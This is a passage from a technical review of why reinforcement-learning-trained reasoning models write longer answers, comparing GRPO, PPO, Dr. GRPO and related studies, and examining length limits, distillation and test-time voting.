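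The other division, by the standard deviation, gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always or almost never gets right. With eight rollouts, a question the model solves once carries 66% as much total weight as one it solves four times, compared with 44% without the division. If hard questions need longer reasoning, this shifts training towards questions that need it, though Liu and colleagues treat it as a separate bias and do not attribute longer responses to it.

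Other groups had also seen answers grow under PPO, an older method whose formula doesn't divide by length. Liu and colleagues read the code of five popular open-source projects and found that all five divide by response length in their PPO training anyway, so this growth isn't clear counterevidence. The practice is older than GRPO, and they guess that it came from pretraining code, where every sequence has the same length and dividing by it does no harm.

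### PPO and the size of the loss

Fatemi and colleagues, writing a month after Liu and colleagues, also blame the training calculation, but they start from PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization). PPO trains a second network, the value model, to predict the final reward from the text so far. Write $V(s_t)$ for its prediction at token t, and $r_t$ for the reward at that token, which is zero until the last one. The change in expectation at each token, and the advantage PPO computes from those changes, are

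$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad \hat A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

The setting λ determines how far back a surprise travels. At the last token the surprise is R, the reward minus the value model's final prediction. With λ at the common setting of 0.95, R reaches a token 14 places earlier at about half strength, and a token 100 places earlier at 0.6%. Added over the whole rollout, these weights come to 1/(1 − λ), or 20, however long the rollout is. Averaging over T tokens therefore gives a loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce) of roughly

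$$L_{\text{avg}} \approx -\frac{R}{T(1-\lambda)}$$

For a wrong answer with R = −0.5, the loss is 0.01 at 1,000 tokens and 0.001 at 10,000. Fatemi and colleagues conclude that PPO favors long answers when the model is wrong. For right answers, the loss is negative and is lower when the answer is shorter. If λ is 1, the main term is −R regardless of length.

The approximation leaves out small changes in the value model's estimates over the course of the answer. If each change is at most ε, together they can contribute up to about ε/(1 − λ), or 20ε, and this bound doesn't shrink as the answer grows. At 10,000 tokens, ε would have to be below 0.00005 to guarantee that the main term is larger. In practice the changes partly cancel, so this weakens the guarantee more than it refutes the argument.

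A bigger problem is that a smaller loss on longer answers doesn't by itself create an incentive to write them. When training computes an update, the rollouts already exist and their lengths are fixed. The update is based on how the loss would change if particular tokens became more or less probable. It doesn't compare a loss of 0.01 on one rollout with 0.001 on another and favour the second. Fatemi and colleagues trained a small model with PPO on four olympiad problems that it never solved, saw the loss fall as the answers grew, and called this direct evidence that reducing the loss drives length. But by their own formula, the loss would fall this way whatever made the answers grow.

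PPO still creates an incentive to write longer answers because of how the final surprise reaches the token that ends the answer. When the answer is wrong, that token receives the full penalty, while the thousands of earlier decisions to keep writing are too far away to receive much of it. A wrong answer therefore makes stopping less likely at that point. Because of the division by T, this effect is ten times as strong at 1,000 tokens as at 10,000. Liu and colleagues found the same division in the PPO code and regard it as a mistake.

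The incentive also depends on R staying negative. On a question the model always fails, an accurate value model would predict −0.5, so the surprise would be zero and the push would disappear. Fatemi and colleagues argue that the value model never quite reaches that prediction, because its own training also holds it close to its earlier predictions. If so, the growth in length under PPO depends on how far the value model lags, which will differ from one training run to another.

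### What a wrong answer does to stopping

In a separate theorem for GRPO, Fatemi and colleagues prove that training can reduce the loss by making the final stop token less probable when a rollout's advantage is negative and more probable when it is positive. They say a negative advantage is enough to encourage longer answers.

The proof holds every earlier token fixed and varies only the last one. But a rollout of 1,000 tokens also contains 999 places where the model could have stopped and didn't, and a negative advantage makes those choices less likely too. To see how the two effects compare, imagine a model that stops with the same small probability h at every token. Its chance of writing exactly T tokens is $(1-h)^{T-1}h$, and the logarithm of that chance changes with h at the rate

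$$\frac{1-hT}{h(1-h)}$$

Since the average length is 1/h, this is positive for rollouts shorter than average and negative for longer ones. A negative advantage reverses the sign, so training on a wrong answer makes the model stop later if the answer is shorter than average and sooner if it is longer. The theorem is right about the last token, but it doesn't imply that training on wrong answers makes answers longer.

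This also shows what dividing by length does. In the four-rollout example the average length is 550 tokens, so the push on h is proportional to the advantage times (1 − T/550). Positive numbers mean stopping sooner:

| Rollout | Push on stopping, GRPO | Push on stopping, Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Right, 100 tokens | +0.0082 | +0.41 |
| Right, 1,000 tokens | −0.0008 | −0.41 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −0.0082 | −0.41 |
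| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | +0.0008 | +0.41 |
| Both right answers | +0.0074 | 0 |
| Both wrong answers | −0.0074 | 0 |

Without the division, the effects of the short and long right answers cancel, as do those of the wrong ones. Dividing makes the short answer in each pair outweigh the long one, so right answers push the model towards stopping sooner and wrong answers push it towards stopping later, as Liu and colleagues said. A real model's chance of stopping varies enormously from token to token, but the cancellation does not depend on the value of h.

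### The dispute over the division

Liu and colleagues were describing the weight per token, which falls tenfold between the two answer lengths in the first table. These weights determine how the model's choices change. Fatemi and colleagues object that a longer answer increases the number of terms in the sum as well as the divisor, so the average need not shrink. This is true of the weight per answer, which is 1 at both lengths, but it does not refute the claim about individual tokens. A later theorem in Fatemi and colleagues' paper relies on the effect they dispute. It shows that, of two right answers with the same advantage, the shorter generally gets the stronger update because each answer's update is divided by its length.

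Tang and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with Liu and colleagues' account, because they divide by answer length to stop answers from growing. In their first stage of training, they sum over tokens without dividing, much as Dr. GRPO does, because they want the base model's short answers to become longer. The answers are too long after that stage, so they fine-tune the base model on shortened versions of the trained model's solutions, then resume reinforcement learning with the factor $1/|o_i|$ restored. On a smaller model of 104 billion parameters, they report that the undivided sum lengthened answers while the divided one kept their length flat.

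Their explanation is that without the division, the size of the update grows with the length of the answer, so long right answers get more reinforcement. In the first table, the long right answer does get a weight of +500, compared with +50 for the short one, but the long wrong answer gets −500. Larger updates therefore don't favor longer answers by themselves, and in the second table the undivided updates cancel. The undivided sum lengthens answers only if something else favors long ones. The most likely candidate is that long answers are right more often, which is plausible when training starts from a base model that writes too little.

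How often the model is right may explain the rest of the disagreement. Suppose that k of the N rollouts for a question are right. The total advantage of the right answers is $\sqrt{k(N-k)}$, and the total for the wrong ones is the same with a minus sign. If right and wrong answers have the same mix of lengths, their effects on the model's tendency to stop cancel at every success rate. This would happen if the model could not distinguish a promising line of work from a failing one, because it would then be equally likely to stop in either case.

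In practice, the text of a failing attempt often looks different from that of a successful one, as the recalculations in wrong AIME attempts suggest. A model can then learn to stop sooner when an attempt is succeeding and later when it is failing. Suppose training shortens right answers and lengthens wrong ones by the same amount. When two of eight rollouts are right, the average length rises because three-quarters of the answers get longer. It falls when six are right and stays the same when four are.

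*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* also states that dividing by length shortens answers when accuracy is high and lengthens them when it is low. It describes how this balance shifts toward shorter answers under Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), which has the same bias as GRPO but clips whole answers instead of single tokens. In practice, this clipping discards more wrong answers than right ones, so the right answers dominate each update. The paper reports that the same model's answers became steadily shorter under GSPO but longer under GRPO.

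This rule fits much of the evidence on both sides. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter base model on competition problems, where wrong answers were presumably common at first. The trillion-parameter model began its second stage of reinforcement learning already solving about 90% of AIME problems, so if it did as well on its training questions, dividing by length should have kept its answers from growing longer. The rule explains less well why the 104-billion-parameter model's answers stayed about the same length, because that model also started from a base model. Tang and colleagues also clip differently from standard GRPO, so dividing by length is not the only difference between their runs and those of Liu and colleagues.

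### Checks that share the credit

Another explanation would apply even if nobody divided by length: checks written after the answer share the credit for finding it. Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models*, make this argument precise. They locate answer emergence by scanning a rollout sentence by sentence until a program can extract an answer and verify it. If that happens at sentence $k^*$ out of K, the update from the chain of thought is approximately

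$$g \approx \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{A}{Z}\left(\sum_{s\le k^*}\psi_s + \sum_{k^*<s\le K}\psi_s\right)\right]$$

where $\psi_s$ is the change in parameters that would make sentence s more probable, A is the rollout's advantage, and Z is the number of sentences that count towards the loss. The same A/Z multiplies both sums. Wei and colleagues add that this doesn't mean training reinforces every sentence after the answer. Their claim is that it will do so when continuing past the answer goes together with success.

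To test that condition, they trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, rewarding only correct answers and correct format, as DeepSeek had done for R1-Zero. They counted words related to checking before and after $k^*$, and both counts rose during training, along with accuracy on AIME 2024. They also counted how often each rollout repeated its final answer after first stating it. Among rollouts for the same question, the correct ones repeated their answer more often than the incorrect ones. This difference was slight but already present early in training.

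One of their examples follows a single question through training, which asks how many minutes a woman's walk takes. The walk takes 3 hours and 24 minutes, or 204 minutes. Early in training, the model found the time in hours and minutes but answered 344. Later it correctly converted the time to 204. Later still, it gave 204, wrote "Wait, let's ensure all steps are accurate," reworked the problem and gave 204 again.

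Shared credit does not by itself create a preference for checking. Suppose a model that has found the right answer checks it 60% of the time, stops immediately 40% of the time, and is right either way. In ten such rollouts, the model checks in six and stops in four, and all ten get the same positive advantage. Each check raises the model's tendency to check in proportion to the 40% probability of stopping, and each immediate stop lowers that tendency in proportion to the 60% probability of checking. These effects cancel, since 6 × 0.4 − 4 × 0.6 = 0. If the formula divides by length, the immediate stops get more weight per token, so training makes checking less likely.

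Training favors checking only if rollouts that check succeed more often than rollouts that stop from the same point. The comparison in Wei and colleagues' data holds the question constant but not the point reached. A wrong rollout may have wavered between several answers and settled on its last one late, leaving less room to repeat it than a right rollout that found its answer early. Some of the difference in repeats could therefore arise even if checking didn't improve accuracy. Checking words also became more common before the answer, which suggests a general habit that spread through the whole chain rather than one specific to text after the answer.

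If checks do help now and then, shared credit strengthens the effect described in the first explanation. Suppose one check in fifty corrects a wrong answer. Training can't reward that check separately from the other forty-nine, so it makes checking in general more likely. *RL in Name Only?* makes the stronger claim that equal credit for every token, combined with length scaling, is the root cause of growing answers. Wei and colleagues' comparison runs suggest that training with shared credit doesn't always lengthen reasoning. When they gave three finished Qwen3 reasoning models about 100 further steps of ordinary GRPO, average thinking length fell by 2% to 9%.

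### Questions the model already solves

None of this explains why the excess length is worst on easy questions, where a shorter answer would be just as good. GRPO often provides no training signal on these questions.

Fatemi and colleagues derive the advantage in closed form. If k of N rollouts are right, the average reward is k/N and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{(k/N)(1-k/N)}$. Subtracting the average from a right answer's reward of 1 and dividing by the standard deviation gives

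$$A_{\text{right}} = \frac{1-k/N}{\sqrt{(k/N)(1-k/N)}} = \sqrt{\frac{N-k}{k}}$$

and the same steps for a wrong answer give $-\sqrt{k/(N-k)}$. As k approaches N, the advantage of a right answer shrinks, and at k = N it is zero. If one rollout answers 2 + 3 in 39 tokens and another takes 901, and the whole group is right, training favors neither.

If a model gets a question right 99.9% of the time, all 16 rollouts in a group will be right about 98% of the time. In most of the remaining groups, 15 rollouts are right and one is wrong. Each right rollout then has an advantage of +0.26 and the wrong one has −3.87, so what the model learns depends heavily on how that one rollout failed. If it answered too hastily, the model learns to stop later. Dr. GRPO gives these groups less weight by not dividing by the standard deviation, but groups with no wrong rollouts still contribute nothing.

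Groups with no signal are common. *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models* (Mu, Zeng et al., 2025) drew eight rollouts for every problem in two widely used training sets. Only 46.9% of the problems in one and 27.1% in the other produced a mixture of right and wrong answers. The remaining problems were either too hard or too easy, so their share overstates how much training on easy questions is wasted. The figures also depend on the model, since more of the problems would be easy for a stronger one.

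When the advantage is zero, only GRPO's optional penalty for drifting from a reference model still affects training, if the developers have kept it. Fatemi and colleagues trained a small model on four problems it never solved, which left only this penalty, and the answers collapsed to fewer than 80 tokens. So the penalty can shorten answers, though hardly in a useful way. Liu and colleagues and Wei and colleagues train without it, and Tang and colleagues omit it in their later stages.

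A model uses the same parameters to answer easy and hard questions, so a habit of checking that increases reward on hard questions can carry over to easy ones, where the reward does nothing to reverse it. Consistent with this, Tang and colleagues report that their model's answers to simple questions that it already answered correctly at the first attempt kept getting longer during training. They call this "length inertia" and attribute it to the model learning that longer answers are a safer way to get reward. But when every rollout in a group is correct, extra tokens bring no additional reward, so habits carried over from harder questions are the more likely cause.

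## What training experiments show about growing length

It is hard to identify why answers grow longer during training, because the model, its success rate and sometimes the length limit all change at the same time. The best way to separate these causes is to run the training twice, changing only one thing. Researchers have done this for the training formula, the choice of questions, the length limit and the examples a model imitates. Training runs are expensive, so most of these experiments use models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

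### Training with and without the division by length

Liu and colleagues compared standard GRPO with their correction, Dr. GRPO, which removes the division by answer length and by the group's standard deviation. They trained the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B with each method, using questions from the MATH training set and a reward of 1 for a correct final answer. During training, they tested both models on five sets of mathematics problems, including AIME 2024 and MATH500.

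In training runs with GRPO and Dr. GRPO, reward and answer length rose together at first. When the reward gains slowed, answers kept getting longer under GRPO, while Dr. GRPO limited the growth. On the test problems, wrong answers were much shorter under Dr. GRPO, and accuracy stayed about as high.

Liu and colleagues had predicted this. Growth in length that continues after reward gains have slowed is hard to explain as improved reasoning, and the correction mainly shortened wrong answers. But the early growth occurred under both formulas, so dividing by length can't be its only cause. Longer answers may have been right more often at that stage.

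The experiment also removed two divisions at once, one by length and one by the standard deviation. Without the division by the standard deviation, questions that the model almost always fails carry less weight. If those questions get the longest answers, this change alone could have reduced length. A third run that removed only the division by length would have isolated its effect. Tang and colleagues made that comparison on a much larger model, where removing the division by length made answers longer.

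Liu and colleagues repeated their comparison on a Llama-3.2-3B model that had been further pretrained on mathematical text. Under GRPO, accuracy and length rose together, as they had for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, while Dr. GRPO again restrained the length. Someone who had seen only the GRPO run might have concluded that long reasoning had emerged in Llama. The Llama result makes it less likely that the effect is peculiar to Qwen2.5, whose base models are unusual in readily answering questions without any special prompt. Liu and colleagues suspect this is because the models' pretraining text included questions paired with answers.

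### Problems the model never solves

Fatemi and colleagues tested whether training would make answers longer even if longer answers never succeeded. They started with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that had learned to reason at length by imitating DeepSeek-R1. They chose four olympiad problems from OlympiadBench that the model had failed to solve in many attempts, and trained it only on those, using PPO and a limit of 20,000 tokens. Every attempt during training earned a reward of −0.5, but the answers still grew longer.

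The falling loss in this run does not explain the growth in length, for the reasons given in the discussion of PPO's formula. No long answer ever received a higher reward than a short one, so the model could not have learned from its rewards that extra thinking helps. Rising length during training is therefore not good evidence that the length is useful. However, the run covers only four problems, and some of the change could be random drift.

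When Fatemi and colleagues used GRPO to train the same model on impossible questions, its answers collapsed, so such questions don't lengthen answers under every training method. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with GRPO, so the PPO result does not directly explain why R1-Zero's answers grew.

### Problems it sometimes solves

The results were different on problems that the model could occasionally solve. Fatemi and colleagues chose three sets of four problems from AIME 2024. Over 64 attempts at each problem, the average success rates for the sets were 37.5%, 25% and 16%. They trained on each set with both PPO and GRPO. In all six cases, accuracy rose while answers became shorter.

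This is surprising for GRPO on the hardest set, where about five in six attempts failed at the start, because dividing by length should lengthen answers when most of them are wrong. But that rule assumes that right and wrong answers have the same mix of lengths. When Fatemi and colleagues tested the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024, its right answers averaged 7,462 tokens and its wrong ones 14,269. Some of that gap arises because harder problems draw longer answers, but Wang and colleagues found that longer attempts were less accurate even on the same problem.

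Suppose the model makes eight attempts at one problem, and gets two right in 7,000 tokens each and six wrong in 14,000 each. The average is 12,250 tokens. Because the right answers are shorter than average and the wrong ones are longer, reinforcing the right answers and discouraging the wrong ones both teach the model to stop sooner, whether or not the formula divides by length.

A reward for correctness alone can therefore shorten answers, as long as the model's shorter attempts are correct more often than its longer ones. The same reward should lengthen the answers of a base model that writes too little, if its longer attempts succeed more often. This would explain why similar training makes answers longer in some experiments and shorter in others.

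### Shortening answers with eight problems

Fatemi and colleagues based a remedy on this effect. After a model has learned to reason on hard problems, they train it further on problems it can sometimes solve. They trained two distilled models with PPO on eight problems from the hardest level of the MATH training set. A correct boxed answer earned +1, a wrong boxed answer −0.5, and an attempt without a boxed answer −1. They also tried GRPO on eight MATH problems, but learning stalled once the model could solve them all.

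The table gives accuracy and average length in tokens before and after the PPO training. MMLU-STEM is a set of multiple-choice questions in science and engineering.

| Test | 1.5B model: accuracy | 1.5B model: tokens | 7B model: accuracy | 7B model: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 84.2% → 81.0% | 4,842 → 1,965 | 92.9% → 90.3% | 3,718 → 2,041 |
| AIME 2024 | 32.5% → 30.0% | 12,104 → 6,752 | 53.3% → 51.7% | 10,510 → 6,632 |
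| AMC 2023 | 70.6% → 69.4% | 7,847 → 2,936 | 89.4% → 88.1% | 5,674 → 3,220 |
| MMLU-STEM | 40.6% → 53.1% | 2,597 → 821 | 50.7% → 58.1% | 1,093 → 701 |
| Average | 57.0% → 58.4% | 6,848 → 3,119 | 71.6% → 72.1% | 5,249 → 3,149 |

The smaller model's answers became 54% shorter on average, and the larger model's 40% shorter. Both models lost between one and three points on every mathematics test, and average accuracy rose only because of MMLU-STEM, so Fatemi and colleagues are too generous in saying that accuracy stayed the same or improved. The MMLU-STEM gain may have little to do with conciseness. Training penalized any attempt without a boxed answer, so the models may have scored better partly because they put their answers in the required format. The researchers also chose which stage of training to report by looking for short answers with reasonable accuracy, which probably makes the trade-off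 look a little better than it is.

After training on eight problems, the small model scored three points lower on MATH500 but used 59% fewer tokens. Most of the length it had learned from DeepSeek-R1 was contributing very little on these problems. A plausible explanation is that the model could already write short correct answers and the training made them more common. Eight problems are unlikely to have taught it much new mathematics.

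The retrained model also did better than the original when both always chose the most probable next token instead of sampling. Retraining raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score from 70% to 81% on MATH500 and from 13.3% to 23.3% on AIME 2024, though the AIME gain is only three problems. Fatemi and colleagues describe this as greater robustness. They note elsewhere that language models can get stuck in endless repetition, so the retraining may have removed some of these loops, which would save tokens and correct some answers.

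### Raising the length limit

Tang and colleagues trained models of 104 billion and one trillion parameters, but ran their comparison experiments only on the smaller one to save computation. In one experiment, they trained it with a limit of about 16,000 tokens per answer and again with about 32,000. The higher limit nearly doubled the average answer length but improved reward only slightly.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers also jumped in length when its developers doubled the limit, but that happened partway through a single run. Comparing two runs with different limits gives better evidence that the limit itself affects length. It could do so through the reward. Tang and colleagues give credit only to answers that end properly, so with a limit of 16,000 tokens, any longer attempt earns nothing, even if it would have reached the right answer. Raising the limit to 32,000 allows correct attempts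 between the two limits to earn credit.

Tang and colleagues go further and conclude that the model uses whatever length it is allowed, lengthening its answers uniformly across all problems. A doubled average length doesn't establish that, because it could come from very long answers to a minority of hard problems. They estimate that 67.6% of mathematics problems can be solved within about 4,000 tokens, so doubling the length of those answers as well would waste many tokens.

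Their evidence about easy questions is length inertia, meaning that answers kept growing on simple questions the model got right at the first attempt. But they seem to have selected these questions afresh from each training batch, and as the model improves, it gets more questions right at the first attempt, including harder ones. Suppose 100 questions qualify early on, with answers of 500 tokens each. If another 100 with answers of 2,000 tokens each qualify later, the average rises to 1,250 tokens, even though the answers to the first 100 haven't changed.

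Tracking a fixed set of questions would avoid this problem. Growth on easy questions is still plausible, since Chen and colleagues found the most waste there in finished models, but the length-inertia curve doesn't show how much of that waste arose during training. Tang and colleagues attribute the inertia partly to not dividing the sum by length. Dividing by length stopped the average answer from growing, so the inertia may not be a general feature of reinforcement learning.

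They also compared four training methods on the 104-billion-parameter model, keeping the data and learning rate the same. The methods differ mainly in how they treat tokens whose probability has already changed a lot. Standard GRPO stops reinforcing such a token for the rest of the update. The limit is relative, so rare tokens reach it after a tiny absolute change. If the limit is a 20% increase, a token with a probability of 0.1% can rise only to 0.12%. Two newer methods, DAPO and CISPO, give rare tokens more influence. Reward and length both rose faster with them than with GRPO, though training was less stable. Length grew little with GSPO, which applies the limit to whole answers instead of single tokens.

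Tang and colleagues argue that the words a base model needs for step-by-step reasoning start out rare, so a method that amplifies rare tokens brings out long reasoning sooner. If so, some of the growth in length comes from the same change that improves accuracy, and removing all of it would slow learning. Their GSPO result agrees with *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, which reported that answers shrank under GSPO.

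### Learning length from examples

A model can also pick up long reasoning without any reinforcement learning of its own. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, studied this with questions that nobody can answer because they lack a necessary piece of information. They built four sets:

- 50 formulas with undefined variables, such as "What is the value of ln(a + b)?"
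- 300 elementary word problems in which the question belongs to a different story
- 582 problems from GSM8K with one number removed
- 58 problems from MATH with one premise removed

The right response is to point out what is missing, or to decline to answer. The share of responses that do so is the *abstention rate*, which the researchers measured with GPT-4o as a judge. These are its results on the GSM8K problems:

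| Model | Tokens, complete question | Tokens, number removed | Abstention rate, number removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 246 | 219 | 44.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |
| o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
| o1 | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |

The three reasoning models wrote two to four times as much when a number was missing, while the two ordinary chat models wrote about the same amount either way. In 95.5% of its responses, DeepSeek-R1 expressed doubt that the question was solvable, on average at about the second step of its reasoning. It then kept going, guessing at what the user might have meant. But long reasoning doesn't always prevent a model from abstaining, since o1 abstained more often than either chat model.

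To test whether a model can learn this behavior from another model's responses, Fan and colleagues fine-tuned a chat model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on just 50 DeepSeek-R1 responses to the undefined formulas. They then tested it on the GSM8K problems, which are quite different. Its answers became much longer on both complete and incomplete problems. It also abstained less often and, unlike before, wrote more on incomplete problems than on complete ones.

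Surprisingly few examples were enough to lengthen the answers to a different kind of question. The experiment does not show that the missing information mattered, because it did not include a comparison model tuned on 50 of DeepSeek-R1's responses to ordinary questions. Any 50 long responses might have lengthened the answers as much.

The drop in abstention can be explained more directly by the training examples. DeepSeek-R1 abstained on only three of the 50 formulas (6%). If the training examples were typical of its responses, nearly all of them showed a model answering a question that has no answer, at an average length of 4,757 tokens. The chat model learned to do the same, so its lower abstention rate doesn't show that long reasoning by itself makes models abstain less. Fan and colleagues suspect that the habit begins in reinforcement learning that constrains length too little, and then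 spreads when developers train other models on the resulting models' outputs, but their experiment tests only whether it spreads.

Developers can also use imitation to shorten answers. After the first stage of reinforcement learning, Tang and colleagues had their trillion-parameter model answer each training question several times. They kept the shortest correct answer and had the model remove redundant parts. They then fine-tuned the original base model on these trimmed answers, a step they call self-distillation. They report that the resulting model reasoned much more concisely and was more accurate on all seven mathematics tests, rising from 84.2% to 88.1% on AIME 2026, for example.

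Shortening the examples evidently did not reduce the model's accuracy, but brevity may not have caused the improvement. The fine-tuning also used only correct answers and removed small numerical mismatches between the software that generated answers and the software that trained the model. Selecting the shortest correct answer can favor lucky guesses, because a model that skips steps will sometimes be right in very few tokens.

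Tang and colleagues also used 100,000 of their model's solutions to train Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.3-70B. The resulting models averaged 78.4% and 74.5%, compared with 72.6% and 70.0% for versions distilled from DeepSeek-R1 using 800,000 examples. More concise examples therefore don't necessarily produce a weaker student. But their model was also better at mathematics than DeepSeek-R1, so the comparison can't show that conciseness helped.

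### Runs in which answers did not grow

Training a base model on correctness can make it considerably more accurate without making its answers much longer. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with PPO on 5,000 MATH problems. Its accuracy rose from 71.6% to 79.8% on MATH500, and from 7.7% to 14.3% on three years of AIME problems. The base model's median answer on MATH500 was 466 tokens long. After training, the median was between 433 and 557 tokens in every run, including runs with other kinds of questions and rewards.

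Yin and colleagues weighted all tokens in a batch equally, without dividing by each answer's length, which avoids the bias that Liu and colleagues describe. They also set λ, which determines how far back PPO carries a prediction error, to 1. Fatemi and colleagues warn that this setting may favor shorter answers, whether right or wrong, so neither account predicts growth here. But the limit of only 3,072 tokens could also explain the lack of growth, as could the short training, which lasted 60 rounds compared with 10,400 steps for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Equal weighting also resembles the undivided sum that lengthened answers in Tang and colleagues' 104-billion-parameter model, which had far more room to grow.

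In the same experiment, Yin and colleagues tested the mathematics-trained model on Arena-Hard, a set of general user requests. Whether training lengthened or shortened these responses depends on which average one reports. The trained model's median response was longer than the base model's (734 tokens against 613), but its mean response was much shorter (861 against 1,444). The base model reached the 4,096-token limit on a quarter of the requests, and the trained model on only 3%. A drop in the number of extremely long responses may also explain why answers shrank early in training in several of the studies that Hu and colleagues surveyed.

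In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B on 374 short Python programming tasks, to study how well models learn when the automatic check makes mistakes. The median answer became shorter both with accurate rewards and when they reversed the test results for a random 10% of the groups. Meanwhile, Qwen3 8B's average score on held-out tasks rose from 0.49 to 0.88 with accurate rewards.

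Here too, the length limit may have been the main reason answers got shorter. Early in training, the models wrote long and sometimes repetitive reasoning, with many paragraphs beginning "Alternatively" or "But wait", and some answers reached the limit of 4,096 tokens before giving any code. An answer without a code block scored −0.25, so the models could raise their scores by finishing within the limit. Plesner and colleagues did not measure how often answers were cut off, and they do not claim to know why length fell. Their formula also divided by length, which should shorten answers once most of them are right.

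The runs differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Starting model | Training questions | Method | Answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Base, 1.5B | MATH | GRPO | Rose, even after reward slowed |
| Liu and colleagues | Base, 1.5B | MATH | Dr. GRPO | Rose with reward, then stayed in check |
| Tang and colleagues | Base, 104B | Mathematics | Sum not divided by length | Rose |
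| Tang and colleagues | Base, 104B | Mathematics | Sum divided by length | Flat |
| Yin and colleagues | Base, 4B | MATH | PPO, equal weight per token | Flat |
| Fatemi and colleagues | Reasoning, 1.5B | Four problems never solved | PPO | Rose |
| Fatemi and colleagues | Reasoning, distilled | AIME problems solved 16–38% of the time | PPO and GRPO | Fell |
| Plesner and colleagues | Reasoning, 8B and 9B | Python tasks | GRPO | Fell |

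The starting model predicts whether answers grow or shrink during training better than the training method does. Answers grew or stayed the same length in base models, which begin with short solutions, and shrank in models that already reasoned at length, provided those models solved some of the questions. In Wei and colleagues' runs, ordinary GRPO also slightly shortened the reasoning of three finished Qwen3 models. This pattern would be expected if a correctness reward moves the length of a model's answers towards that of its successful attempts.

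The evidence comes from only a handful of studies, and the length limits were tightest in two of the runs where answers did not get longer. A proper test would apply one training recipe to a base model and to a reasoning model built from it, with a length limit high enough that neither model often reached it. Researchers could also check before training whether longer attempts at the same question succeed more often, and then see whether this predicts if answers get longer or shorter.

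### Applying the results to commercial models

In the open models tested, the paired runs show that altering the training formula, raising the length limit or choosing different examples for imitation can change answer length. The runs on selected problems suggest that question difficulty also affects it. How much each factor contributes to unnecessary length in a commercial model depends on choices that companies rarely publish, such as the longest answer they allow in training, the share of questions the model never solves, and whether the reward already penalizes length.

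A formula's effect on answer length may also depend on model size. Tang and colleagues found that their 104-billion-parameter model needed a specially designed reward before it would check its own work reliably, whereas their trillion-parameter model began to do so without one. If checking emerges more easily in larger models, a formula that keeps answers at a constant length in the smaller model might not do so in the larger one. The larger model's answers grew steadily in its first stage of training, but there was no comparison run to show why.

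Outsiders also cannot infer the cause of long answers from a finished model's behavior. Twelve redundant solutions to 2 + 3 could come from a bias in the formula, from a checking habit learned on harder problems, or from imitating another model's long answers. A company may also have accepted long answers on easy questions in exchange for better results on hard ones. Telling these causes apart would require the company's training records or a second training run with one setting changed.

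## Sampling, extending and cutting off reasoning without retraining

Anyone who can run an open model can change how much it writes on a question without altering its parameters. They can sample several answers instead of one, add text that keeps a chain of thought going, or cut the chain off. Such experiments take far less computation than training runs, and they test how much the extra tokens improve the answers. If several short chains do better than one long chain of the same total length, the long chain was a poor use of computation.

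### What a vote can gain

The value of several short answers depends largely on how someone chooses among them. Take a question with two possible answers, and suppose that each sample is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. A vote among three samples returns the right answer if two or three of them are right, which has probability

$$0.6^3 + 3(0.6^2)(0.4) = 0.648$$

The same calculation for five samples gives 68.3%, so using five times the tokens raises accuracy by about eight percentage points. If each sample is right only 40% of the time, voting lowers accuracy to 35.2% with three samples and 31.7% with five. A perfect check would do far better than voting in both cases, because it needs only one right answer among the samples. Five samples contain at least one with probability $1-0.4^5$, or 99%, if each is right 60% of the time, and 92% if each is right 40% of the time.

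Voting works worst on questions with two possible answers, because all the wrong samples give the same answer. If every wrong sample gave a different answer, two right samples out of five would be enough to win, and a model that is right in 40% of its samples would reach the right answer by voting 66% of the time. Contest problems with numerical answers usually fall between these two cases.

These calculations apply to one question at a time. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) point out in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* that putting a test's average accuracy into the coverage formula overestimates coverage, because some questions are much harder than others. For example, a model that always solves the same 60% of questions and never solves the rest has an average accuracy of 60%, but it gains nothing from extra samples, whatever method selects the answer.

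Real models behave like a mixture of the two. Hariri and colleagues drew 80 responses from each of 20 model configurations to 120 contest problems. The median share of problems with at least one right answer rose from 56% with one response to 82% with 80, whereas the formula applied to the average would have predicted nearly 100%. The model with the best single-response accuracy, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507, was right 75.6% of the time. Its 80 responses included a right one for 91.7% of the problems, but a vote among them scored only 78.3%, so without a checker, using 80 times the tokens raised accuracy by less than three points.

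### One long chain or several short ones

In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (April 2025), Ma, He and colleagues tested whether a reasoning model needs its long chain of thought. They took a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and began its response with a dummy thought in which the thinking was already finished, so the model went straight to an ordinary worked solution. They compared this with normal thinking on seven sets of problems in mathematics, programming and formal theorem proving.

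With no limit on length, the model's single answers were more accurate with thinking on five of the seven test sets. On the other two, both theorem-proving sets, it did equally well without thinking and used less than a third of the tokens. Ma and colleagues also compared the two modes at similar token budgets. At about 700 tokens on AMC 2023, a contest easier than AIME, the model scored 51.3% without thinking and 28.9% with it. At around 3,500 tokens, single answers were again more accurate with thinking.

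The 700-token result is weaker evidence against long chains than it looks. This model had learned to write thousands of tokens before answering, and the cap forced it to answer partway through. The test therefore compared a short solution, which the model could usually finish, with a long one, which it couldn't.

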